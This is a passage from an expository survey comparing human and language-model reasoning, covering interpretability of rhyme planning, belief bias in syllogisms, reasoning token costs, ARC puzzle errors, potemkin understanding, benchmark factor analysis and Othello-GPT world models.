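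A doctor also moves from symptoms to possible diagnoses and then to the next question. But a good question should distinguish between the diagnoses, and this experiment doesn't show that Haiku compared how likely visual disturbances were under each. Lindsey and colleagues raise the same doubt about Haiku's response to the case of a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. Haiku sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, which could help distinguish heart failure from a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. The man's symptoms gave only weak input to the features for the second condition, though, and the researchers could not tell whether Haiku had weighed the two conditions against each other.

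The researchers chose the preeclampsia case, a textbook one, because the tracing worked. They say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These cases therefore show that Haiku can take such steps, but not how often it does.

Haiku's rhymes are more surprising, because the model finds possible rhymes before it starts the line, a human-like step that the task does not require. When Haiku wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Haiku then ended that line with "rabbit". The researchers had expected it to leave the rhyme until the end of the line, which it could have done because it writes one token at a time.

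Anthropic reports that when the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", Haiku wrote a sensible line that led up to "green" but didn't rhyme. The planned word therefore affected the words before it as well as the ending. A person writing a couplet may also pick the rhyme first and work towards it. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

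### Validity and plausibility

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid, assuming canines exist, although its conclusion is false. Arguments like this, with two premises and three terms, are called syllogisms. People find it hard to judge syllogisms by form alone and tend to accept conclusions they already believe, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

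Like people, language models can be swayed by how plausible the content of a reasoning problem is. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and models on three tasks. Plausibility made little difference to either group on simple inferences, which both did well on, but strongly affected both on syllogisms. It also had a substantial effect on a harder task, choosing which cards to turn over to test a rule.

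Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gave ten models syllogisms from a balanced set of 1,280. The table compares one of the models, the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B, with people in the experiments that Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard published in 1983. It gives the share of arguments that each accepted as valid:

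| Argument | People | Qwen, answering directly | Qwen, reasoning in writing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 89% | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 56% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 71% | 33% | 13% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 10% | 2% | 0% |

Both people and models accepted believable conclusions more often, whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises, but the size of the effect differed. Believability raised people's acceptance by 61 percentage points for invalid arguments and 33 for valid ones. For Qwen answering directly, the increases were 31 and 39 points. A newer model, Qwen3-14B, differed from people even more, with increases of 6 points for invalid arguments and 36 for valid ones. The people and the models judged different syllogisms, so a fair comparison would need the same items, but these results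 show that people and models can share a bias and still have different patterns of error.

The models' bias nearly disappeared when they wrote out their reasoning. People likewise rely more on believability when they have to answer quickly. Dual-process theory, the most influential explanation of the human bias, attributes it to a fast, intuitive system that a slower, analytical one can correct. Some brain studies support the idea of separate systems.

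Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the bias inside the models. To find a direction for validity, they took a model's average activity when it judged arguments valid and subtracted its average when it judged them invalid. They found a direction for plausibility the same way, using statements the model judged true or false. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between the two was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models. The similarity between the validity direction and the directions for two unrelated yes-or-no judgments was between −0.17 and 0.13.

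Changing a model's activity along the plausibility direction could also reverse its judgments of validity, and changing it along the validity direction could reverse its judgments of truth. So these models seem to represent the two properties partly in the same way, which one would not expect from two separate systems. But this overlap cannot fully explain the bias, which was much smaller when the models reasoned in writing, even though the overlap was about as large.

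### A circuit for syllogisms

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced syllogisms in GPT-2 Medium, the version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. The model had to complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", where the right answer is C. They found a circuit that works in four stages:

1. Some attention heads repeat the first premise, which favours the wrong answer, B.
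2. Other heads detect that B appears in both premises.
3. Another head uses this information to suppress B.
4. Later heads carry the remaining information to the end of the text, where C now scores higher than B.

The model therefore starts with a wrong answer and corrects it. Kim and colleagues contrast this with human experts, who apply abstract rules of inference. A syllogism's conclusion never contains the term that appears in both premises, so a person could get some of these questions right by ruling that term out. But this doesn't show whether a conclusion follows. In "All A are B. All C are B", ruling out B leaves A and C, but it doesn't follow that all A are C.

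When the researchers switched off the other attention heads, this circuit alone restored the model's performance on arguments that used letters instead of words. With real words, the circuit was still necessary. It was nearly enough when the premises were true, but not when they contradicted common knowledge, as in "All people are blond". In that case, other heads that carry world knowledge seem to interfere.

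To test for this interference, Kim and colleagues changed only the subject of the argument, which should not affect whether C scores higher than B. The right answer's average lead hardly changed when the arguments used letters, but with words it fell by 0.66, about three times the original lead, though the effect varied widely between examples. This seems closer to dual-process theory than the overlapping directions are, because one set of components responds to the argument's form and others to its content. However, GPT-2 Medium chose correctly in only 67% of arguments of this form and 4% of arguments of the hardest form tested. The researchers found similar suppression in several newer models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters.

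Other experiments suggest that models can have better information about whether an argument is valid than their answers show. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) built about 16,000 syllogisms and shifted models' internal activity along the direction that separated correct judgments from biased ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, this cut measured bias from 31 to 14 on a 100-point scale and raised accuracy from 78% to 85%. The method did not help two of the eight models when they answered without examples. Adjusting the shift to the internal activity each argument produced helped with models that had not responded.

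The task doesn't require belief bias, so this resemblance is stronger evidence of a shared method than the step through Texas. But similar experience could also produce the same bias in systems that use different methods. Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest that most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, and therefore true conclusions. A model trained on such text could learn to treat a true conclusion as a sign of validity. People, too, hear sound arguments more often than valid ones with absurd conclusions.

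### Solving time and tokens

Developers train reasoning models to write out their working before answering. The model runs once for each token it writes, so a longer text takes more computation, and its length is a rough counterpart to human response time. Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT compared the two in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, using four kinds of reasoning in an early version and seven in the published one. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they timed people to the millisecond and counted the tokens that models wrote on the same problems.

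Problems that took people longer generally took the models more tokens. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens. Puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which involve working out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid, took the most of both. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between people's average times and the model's average token counts across the seven tasks, where 1 would be a perfect match. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57, which means that token counts accounted for about a third of the variation in people's times.

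Question length alone could produce a correlation like this, since people take longer to read longer questions and models may write more about them. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which tested inference to the most likely explanation, question length had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times. After the researchers removed the part of each measure that length could predict, the correlation between the measures remained highly significant for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, so length did not fully explain it.

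Critics have also objected that models write long texts even for 2 + 2, and that the text may not reflect the computation behind the answer. Another critic compared people and models to a bird and a car, which both take longer on a longer journey but move in different ways. De Varda and colleagues replied that they claim a match at the "rational" level rather than the algorithmic one. In Marr's terms, the same parts of a problem may take more work for both people and models even if they use different procedures.

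Hu and Wang looked for a more specific match in arithmetic. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways, such as adding two numbers or three, and adding with or without a carry. They tested two sizes of GPT-OSS at three effort settings, with sums written in figures or words, and the models used more tokens on the harder sums in 47 of 48 comparisons. The carry is the most informative case because it adds a step without adding another number to read. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were in figures but not when they were in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts showed the same pattern.

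This is evidence that models and people follow the same procedure in their written working, at least for addition. A model that writes out the column method needs extra words for a carry, just as a pupil needs an extra step. But Dalton's experiments on Olmo suggest that a model can write carries without having a usable internal carry. Sternberg's memory experiment was informative because competing accounts of the search predicted different response times. Finding that harder problems generally take more work doesn't distinguish between methods in this way, because adding three numbers takes more work than adding two by almost any method.

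Copying the form of a model's written reasoning isn't enough to produce the match with human times. Hu and Wang report that the average correlation with those times fell from 0.64 to 0.34 when developers trained smaller models to imitate a reasoning model's texts. The original models had learned by trial and error, with rewards for right answers.

People and models also differ in how their longer attempts at the same problem turn out. On a given ARC puzzle, people's successful attempts last longer on average than their failed ones, whereas models' failed attempts tend to be the longer ones. The same puzzles are demanding for both, but extra time seems to help people more often, while models are more likely to keep writing without making progress. In some tests of relational reasoning, however, successful attempts are longer than failed ones for both people and models.

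### Wrong answers to ARC puzzles

The intended rule of an ARC puzzle is the one its designer meant to test and most people find. A wrong answer can show which rule someone applied instead, because people's errors are far from random. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 of the puzzles to 260 people, and many of those who failed a puzzle submitted the same wrong grid.

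LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, tried to reconstruct the rules behind such errors. They gave a language model a short program that carries out a puzzle's intended rule, along with a particular wrong answer, and the model proposed changes to a few lines of the program. The researchers ran each changed program and kept it only if it produced exactly that wrong answer. They did this for 6,261 different human errors and 4,166 errors from four configurations of reasoning models.

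The method reproduced about half of the errors in each group. The programs that reproduced human errors differed from the correct one by an average of about three line edits. Trying all of the more than 16 million possible single-line changes reproduced only about a quarter of the human errors tested.

Both groups tended to use rules that were too simple. One puzzle shows part of a pattern inside a frame, and the solver has to find which of eight rotations and reflections fits the coloured squares around it. Two of the most common wrong answers only mirrored the pattern or turned it upside down, which made fourteen lines of the correct program unnecessary. The method tends to produce shorter programs, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers for comparison. On one half of the puzzles, the programs for human errors were 19% shorter than the originals, and those for correct answers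 were 5% shorter.

People and models also adopted rules that fitted only some of the examples. In one puzzle, a person who picked the rightmost object instead of the rarest one would get the first two examples right and the third wrong. Such partial rules accounted for about 21% of the human errors that the method reproduced. On the half of the puzzles with human-written programs, about 41% of these partial rules fitted only the first example or the first few, as if people had settled on a rule early and not checked the rest. Both people and models also linked the wrong features, for example by making an object's colour depend on its position when it should depend on its size.

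LeGris and colleagues take these similarities as signs of satisficing, or stopping at a solution that seems good enough. In the models, reasoning effort predicted how much they simplified and how many of the examples their rules explained. Similar failures are better evidence of a shared way of working than finding the same puzzles hard, because solvers can fail the same puzzle in different ways. But any solver with limited time may stop at a simple rule, however it searches for one.

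The programs also describe the rule behind an answer, not how the person or model arrived at it. The method typically found two different programs for the same human error and left about half of the errors unexplained. A person and a model could both oversimplify the rotation puzzle but use different rules, one mirroring the pattern and the other turning it upside down.

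## What do tests made for people show about a model?

Exams rely on people making predictable mistakes, as people who fail the same ARC puzzle often do. An algebra exam might have twenty of the millions of possible questions, yet a pupil who gets them all right can almost certainly solve the others. Teachers know which mistakes pupils make, such as expanding (a + b)² as a² + b², and write questions to catch each one. Developers now give language models many of the same exams. A high mark means the same thing for a model only if the model tends to go wrong in the ways the examiners expected.

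### Why are a few questions enough for a person?

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this reasoning. One of its examples is the haiku, defined simply as a three-line poem with 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line needs eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so very few questions are needed to reveal the mistake.

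Let X be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might or might not be a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that gives each text in X a 1 if it counts as an example and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F<sub>h</sub> is the set of interpretations that people actually have, including their misunderstandings. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions, S, for which the following holds:

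if f is in F<sub>h</sub> and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

In other words, only a person who has understood the concept can get all the keystone questions right. Suppose that people misunderstand haikus in just three ways, and that an examiner asks whether each of two poems is a haiku:

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about traffic | 5-8-5 poem about frogs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No |
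| The middle line needs eight syllables | No | Yes |
| Any three-line poem counts | Yes | Yes |
| It must be 5-7-5 and about nature | No | No |

Each misunderstanding leads to at least one wrong answer, and neither poem would be enough alone, so the two poems form a keystone.

Now suppose a model accepts 5-7-5 poems but also any poem that mentions autumn. It would get both questions right and then call a limerick about autumn a haiku. No examiner would think to check for this, because people don't make that mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a case potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend. If F<sub>l</sub> is the set of interpretations that models can have, keystone questions are a valid test of models when F<sub>l</sub> = F<sub>h</sub>, or when models have only some of the misunderstandings that people have.

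An exam mark still helps predict performance without this assumption. A model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions drawn in the same way. But a reader needs the assumption to infer that the model can also do things the exam didn't test.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

In an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When Mancoridis and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it explained this correctly. But when they asked it for text that followed the scheme, it supplied words that didn't rhyme, and when they asked whether the words rhymed, it answered no. The researchers argue that no human interpretation of the concept fits this combination of answers.

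To measure how common such failures are, they tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used the definition of each concept as its keystone. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to judge whether examples fitted the concept, to write an example under constraints (such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity"), and to edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

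The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The failure rate on writing ranged from 23% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 62% for Qwen2-VL. The models misjudged about 28% of the examples. The published rate for this task is 0.55 because it doubles the share of wrong answers, so that guessing would score 1. Requiring a model to classify several examples correctly, as well as define the concept, made its later answers only modestly better.

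The researchers tested whether the models were consistently wrong or contradicted themselves. They asked each model to write an example or non-example of a concept, and separately asked it whether the text was an example. GPT-4o disagreed with itself about a third of the time, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so only about 2% of the time. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was no better than most of the other models at writing and editing examples. Contradictory ideas of a concept may explain some of GPT-4o's failures, but they probably don't explain many of DeepSeek-R1's.

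A further test used questions from a standard multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. The grade differed from the expected one in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because a model may also approve a wrong answer. In one published example, a Claude model answered a question about second cousins correctly. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. The model correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong. Many people who know what a second cousin is could make the same mistake.

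No people did these tasks for comparison. The researchers judged from examples that someone who understood the concepts would not fail in the same ways. That is plausible for ABAB rhymes but less so for some other tasks. In one, the model had to invent a game in which a player's best strategy is to choose the first of two actions with a specified probability, and a student who could define the relevant kind of equilibrium could still get this wrong. For the tasks on biases, the right answers were the majority votes of psychologists who judged Reddit posts, and some of those cases may have been unclear. The study therefore shows that these models often failed to apply concepts they could define, but it doesn't show how much more often they fail than people do.

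### Does a failure show that the model lacks the concept?

A model that defines a concept correctly but fails to apply it may still represent the concept internally. Most people can explain what a palindrome is, but few can compose a good one. Rhyming is hard for a language model because it receives tokens instead of sounds and has to learn pronunciation indirectly. Yet Claude 3.5 Haiku picked out possible rhymes before it began a line, so a model can have features useful for rhyming even if it sometimes rhymes badly.

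Under the formal definition, a model that passes the keystone and then misjudges a single poem out of a million has potemkin understanding, because its interpretation differs from f\*. The word "potemkin" suggests something much stronger, a façade with nothing behind it. The measured failure rates are far higher than one in a million, but they are still compatible with a partial or unreliable grasp of the concepts.

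Queloz and Beckmann claim that a person's abilities occur together more reliably than a model's. If so, when a person explains something well, an examiner can assume that the person can also predict it and diagnose problems with it. A model's good explanation is weaker evidence that the model can use what it has explained. It is also risky to infer from a model's wrong answer that it has no sound procedure, because competing signals inside the model may override the procedure before it affects the answer. On this view, Mancoridis and colleagues are right that asking for a definition is a poor way to test a model, but their results don't show that the model understood nothing of what it defined.

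Cognitive scientists describe this gap as one between performance and competence. Performance is what someone does on a particular test or occasion, and competence is the underlying ability. A tired speaker who says "the keys to the cabinet is on the table" performs badly but still knows English grammar. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that researchers should apply this distinction when they compare people with machines, and called for "species-fair" comparisons. Before concluding that a machine lacks an ability, researchers should check whether the test put it under a constraint that people didn't face. The same applies when people do worse than the machine. For example, an image classifier can respond to pixel differences too small for people to see, so when a person and the classifier disagree, the cause may be the person's eyesight and not how either of them classifies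 images.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warn against anthropocentric bias, a tendency to judge models by human standards in ways that hide what the models can do. One form is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when it failed for an unrelated reason, such as the way the question was worded. The other is to dismiss a model's method as not genuinely competent because it differs from the human one.

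### The right grid by an unintended rule

High scores can also make a model look more capable than it is. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, based them on ideas he considered close to innate in people, such as objects, numbers and simple geometry. In a 2024 prize competition, the best program solved about 54% of the puzzles in a private test set. A pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then solved 88% of a different set. High scores prompted claims that models were reasoning with humanlike abstractions.

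*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined this claim using ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 puzzles, with 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". The researchers tested o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They presented each grid either as an image or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 standing for each colour, and asked for the final grid and a rule in words. They compared the models with people who had solved the same puzzles from images in an earlier study.

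When given the puzzles as text, o3 produced the right grid for 77.1% of them, compared with 73.0% for people. Gemini scored 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. Claude lost many marks for formatting errors that have little to do with abstract reasoning, such as adding brackets or commas to the grid, and would have scored 72.5% if the researchers had accepted other formats.

The team also graded the rules by hand. Some matched the intended rule. Others were unintended but still worked on all the examples in the puzzle, and a third group didn't even fit the examples. When four graders independently classified a sample of 192 rules, any two of them agreed about 85% of the time on average. The table shows the rules that accompanied right grids:

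| Solver | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Rule that doesn't fit the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 68% | 22% | 9% |
| o3 with Python | 75.6% | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| Gemini with Python | 60.4% | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude with Python | 55.0% | 80% | 10% | 9% |
| People | 73.0% | 91% | 4% | 5% |

The last three columns are shares of the correct grids. "With Python" means the model could write and run short programs. The figures for people leave out the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify.

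In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours, each coded as a number, and the output is a single coloured cell. A person wrote that the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that appear least often and return the second smallest of them. This fitted the examples and gave the right answer, but it depends on codes that the puzzle's designers chose arbitrarily. If the row is coded 1, 4, 7, both rules pick 4. If it is coded 4, 1, 7, the middle colour is 1, but Claude's rule still picks 4.

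In some puzzles, the solver has to identify which of several overlapping shapes is at the bottom. Claude's unintended rule for one of these was to choose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A partly covered shape often fills less of its rectangle, but so can a shape with holes. About 71% of the models' rules that fitted the examples in this group of puzzles were unintended.

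o3 no longer outperforms people when both the grid and the rule have to be right. It gave the right grid with the intended rule for about 53% of the puzzles, while people did so for between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclassified rules were the intended ones.

The unintended rules also led to wrong grids more often. In o3's run without Python, about 39% of the unintended rules that fitted the examples came with a wrong grid, compared with about 3% of the intended rules. But ARC defines the right grid as the one the intended rule produces. Many rules can fit the same few examples, and ARC assumes that a simple rule about objects and space is better than a complicated one about digits. The puzzles therefore test both whether a solver can find a rule and whether it prefers the same rules as people.

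Beger and colleagues don't count the unintended rules as incorrect, and they note that reasoning unlike a human's can be valuable elsewhere, such as in finding new patterns in protein sequences. They therefore avoid the second form of anthropocentric bias, which here would mean concluding that a model can't reason because it solved a puzzle by an unusual rule. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a high score on these puzzles is not good evidence that a model uses the human concepts.

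The comparison with people isn't quite fair either, because people saw coloured pictures while the models that did well saw digits. This difference may partly explain why people's rules more often mentioned objects, shapes and lines, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers. People given tables of digits might use digit-based shortcuts too, but nobody has tested this.

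Across all the runs with text, at least one of the three models stated the intended rule for 454 of the 480 puzzles, and at least one person did for 476. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 puzzles, its overall scores hardly changed, but its rule fell into the same category all three times on only about 55% of the puzzles. A model could find the intended rule on one run and a shortcut on the next. The models therefore seem to differ from people mostly in which rules they tend to settle on, and less in which rules they can find.

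### The intended rule with the wrong grid

With images, the models' scores collapsed. Without Python, o3 solved 5.6% of the puzzles, Claude 5.2% and Gemini 4.2%. Yet o3 still stated the intended rule for about 30% of them. Python helped o3 a good deal, probably because it could use image-processing software, but all three models still found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid:

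| Model, with images and Python | Right grid | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude | 6.9% | 14.4% |

Many of the mistakes seem to have come from misreading the picture. The models misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or matched colours to the wrong digits. The researchers found such errors in 49% of the o3 answers they could assess and 77% of Gemini's.

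A model that states the right rule and then fails to apply it resembles the one that explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but didn't follow it. Mancoridis and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the model only appears to understand, while Beger and colleagues think the model understands more than its score suggests. For ConceptARC, the second interpretation has better support because the researchers could vary how they presented the puzzles. When o3 read the grids as text and stated the intended rule, it nearly always produced the right grid, so it could evidently apply such rules when it could read the input. The potemkin study has no comparable test. One for rhyme might be to give the model each word's pronunciation and see whether its verses improve.

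### Does the stated rule reveal the method?

These conclusions depend on the rules the models stated, and a model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong. Beger and colleagues therefore checked whether each stated rule matched the grid the model gave with it, whether or not the grid was right. With text, the two matched in 98% of o3's answers, 95% of Gemini's and 92% of Claude's. With images, they matched in at least 93% of each model's answers. The researchers conclude that the rules are reasonable proxies for the models' reasoning.

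The match shows only that the rule predicts the model's output, which is weak equivalence in Pylyshyn's sense. Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistaken account of carrying the 1 in 36 + 59 would pass the same check, because carrying the 1 does give 95. In the middle-colour puzzle, a model could internally pick the second-smallest number, state that it chose the middle colour, and give an answer that fits both rules.

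A wrong grid that matches the model's stated rule is better evidence that the model used that rule, because fewer rules produce that particular grid. An unintended rule is also hard to explain as an imitation of how people describe such puzzles, since people would rarely write about the second-smallest of the least frequent numbers. The check is weakest when a model gives both the intended rule and the right grid, because we would expect the same from a model that used the human concept and from one that used a shortcut and then gave a conventional description.

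Changing the puzzle can show which rule a model uses without anyone looking inside the model. If Claude uses the colour codes, reassigning the digits should change its answers, but it should not affect a solver that looks for the middle colour. Beger and colleagues tried a rough version of this with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "?" in two sets of ARC puzzles. In two runs on the original set, accuracy fell from 77% and 81% to 63% and 67%. On the harder second set, it fell from about 23% in both runs to 17% and 13%. The researchers call the experiment preliminary and suggest that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to their usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to read as a grid, which would lower its score even if it used the intended rules.

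This test measured GPT-5.2's accuracy, but nobody graded its rules. On ConceptARC itself, Beger and colleagues did not test any model released after o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, or use the highest effort settings. Newer models may well solve more of the puzzles, but a higher score would not show whether they also use the intended rules more often.

### Do the scores measure the same ability?

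To find out what a test measures, psychologists can use a statistical method called factor analysis. They look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why some scores tend to rise and fall together. For example, people who know many words also tend to be good at completing number series, and psychologists often explain such links by a factor for general mental ability. The strength of the link between a factor and a test is called a loading. In the simplest case, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in the test's scores that the factor accounts for.

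*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied this method to the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variation overall and more than 57% on each benchmark (all loadings were above 0.76). The paper interprets this as strong evidence of a general capability. It also notes that many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing and so add little to one another.

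This result resembles the general factor in people, but it describes differences between models, not how any one model works. Developers generally improve their models on many tasks at once, so newer and larger models tend to beat older and smaller ones on most benchmarks. That alone could produce a strong general factor, even if each model used unrelated methods for different tasks. Finding a general factor in both groups is therefore poor evidence that people and models solve the problems in the same way.

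With personality tests, the pattern found in people does not even carry over to models. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving human tests to AI, sets out the usual statistical model of a person's answer to a questionnaire item:

X = α + λ<sub>O</sub>θ<sub>O</sub> + λ<sub>C</sub>θ<sub>C</sub> + λ<sub>E</sub>θ<sub>E</sub> + λ<sub>A</sub>θ<sub>A</sub> + λ<sub>N</sub>θ<sub>N</sub>

Here X is the score on the item and α is a constant. Each θ is the person's level of one of five traits (open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and each λ is the item's loading on that trait. Psychologists estimate the loadings from many people's answers. When the researchers estimated them for a language model, none was above 0.3. With a loading of 0.25, open-mindedness accounted for only about 6% (0.25²) of the variation in the model's score on an item.

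Scoring the model's answers to the questionnaire in the usual way would give a number for open-mindedness, but it would not measure that trait. The words in the questions may mean something different to the model, as they can to people from another culture, or the model's answers may not depend on anything like these traits. Estimating the loadings also requires treating a language model as a population of respondents, which *Position* acknowledges is disputable.

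Test designers check exam questions one at a time for bias, for example when a maths question is harder for second-language speakers than for native speakers who are equally good at maths. They compare people from the two groups who have the same score on the rest of the test. If one group still does better on a particular question, the question probably depends on something besides the ability the test is meant to measure.

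Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used this approach with chatbots as one of the groups. They gave a school chemistry test to six chatbots, twenty times each, and compared the results with those of 931 students. The average scores were similar, at about 76% for the chatbots and 71% for the students, but the two groups found different questions hard:

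| Chemistry question | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 16 | 43% | 92% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 22 | 66% | 24% |

After allowing for overall ability, the stricter of two statistical methods flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of the 40 questions in the mathematical part of a university entrance exam. The chatbot group mixed older and newer models from three companies, so these group results may not describe any one model well.

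ConceptARC shows a similar pattern. Given the puzzles as text and allowed to use Python, o3 scored within three percentage points of people overall. But it solved 80% of the counting puzzles, compared with 61% for people, and only 47% of the puzzles that required removing stray marks from a picture, compared with 89% for people. Counting puzzles often have small answer grids, while the clean-up puzzles require reproducing most of a large grid exactly, so part of this gap may again be a matter of performance. Either way, a teacher who knows that a student scored 75% can guess fairly well which questions the student missed, but the same guess could easily be wrong for a model with the same score.

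## Do models that predict well hold the same picture of the world as people?

Some models predict legal moves in a board game, turns on a drive or the paths of planets without stating a rule that researchers could grade. A person who predicted these things well would probably have some picture of the board, the streets or the solar system. In a network, the equivalent of this picture is called a world model, an internal representation of the states of a domain and how they change.

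A network that makes strange mistakes may have a wrong picture of the world, or it may have a correct picture and use it unreliably. Both faults can produce the same mistake, just as a driver can take the same wrong turn by misremembering the streets or by miscounting the corners.

### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move must trap at least one enemy disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. If Black opens on C5, for example, the white disc on D5 lies between the new disc and a black one on E5, so it turns black.

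In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal Othello moves. Each playable square was just a token, and nothing in the set-up specified that C4 is next to C5. Yet the network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games don't explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when the researchers left out of training every game that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games.

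Probes could recover the board from the network's activity, but at first only nonlinear ones did so accurately. They got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer, while linear probes got at least 20% wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong categories. Othello-GPT codes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified about 99.6% of squares correctly.

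The model represents the same board but codes each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of by colour, so the label of a disc that stays black changes every turn. A probe that computes a weighted sum can't recover the disc's colour, because it would have to reverse its reading every other turn. The coding suits the task because one rule about "mine" and "yours" covers both players' legal moves. It is also a natural way for a person to think during a game.

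To check that the network uses this board, Nanda and colleagues changed its activity to represent one disc as belonging to the other player. The network's predictions then differed from the legal moves on the altered board by an average of 0.10 moves, compared with 2.72 without the change. Li and colleagues had obtained a similar result by a more complicated method, even for boards that no legal game could produce. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on the game and found that all of them learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

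To work out the board from a list of moves, a person would update it after each one. Othello-GPT can't do this because a game lasts up to 60 moves and each run passes through only eight layers. Researchers who examined its neurons in 2024 found many narrow rules instead. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It doesn't respond to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result.

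The researchers also found 610 neurons that each detect arrangements that make one particular move legal. Their best guess was that the network relies on many independent heuristics, though they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a compact algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about arithmetic later that year.

The network doesn't always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, it often identified the legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the one where it had the complete board. Late in the game an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. But even at this stage, changing the internal board changed the predictions, which suggests the network uses the board alongside any simpler rules.

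### The taxi model's impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether a transformer could learn the map of Manhattan from directions alone. They used a street network with 4,580 intersections and turned journeys between taxi pickup and drop-off points into lists of moves, such as north or south-west. Each list began with the origin and destination. They trained separate models on shortest paths, on shortest paths calculated with slightly altered distances, and on random walks.

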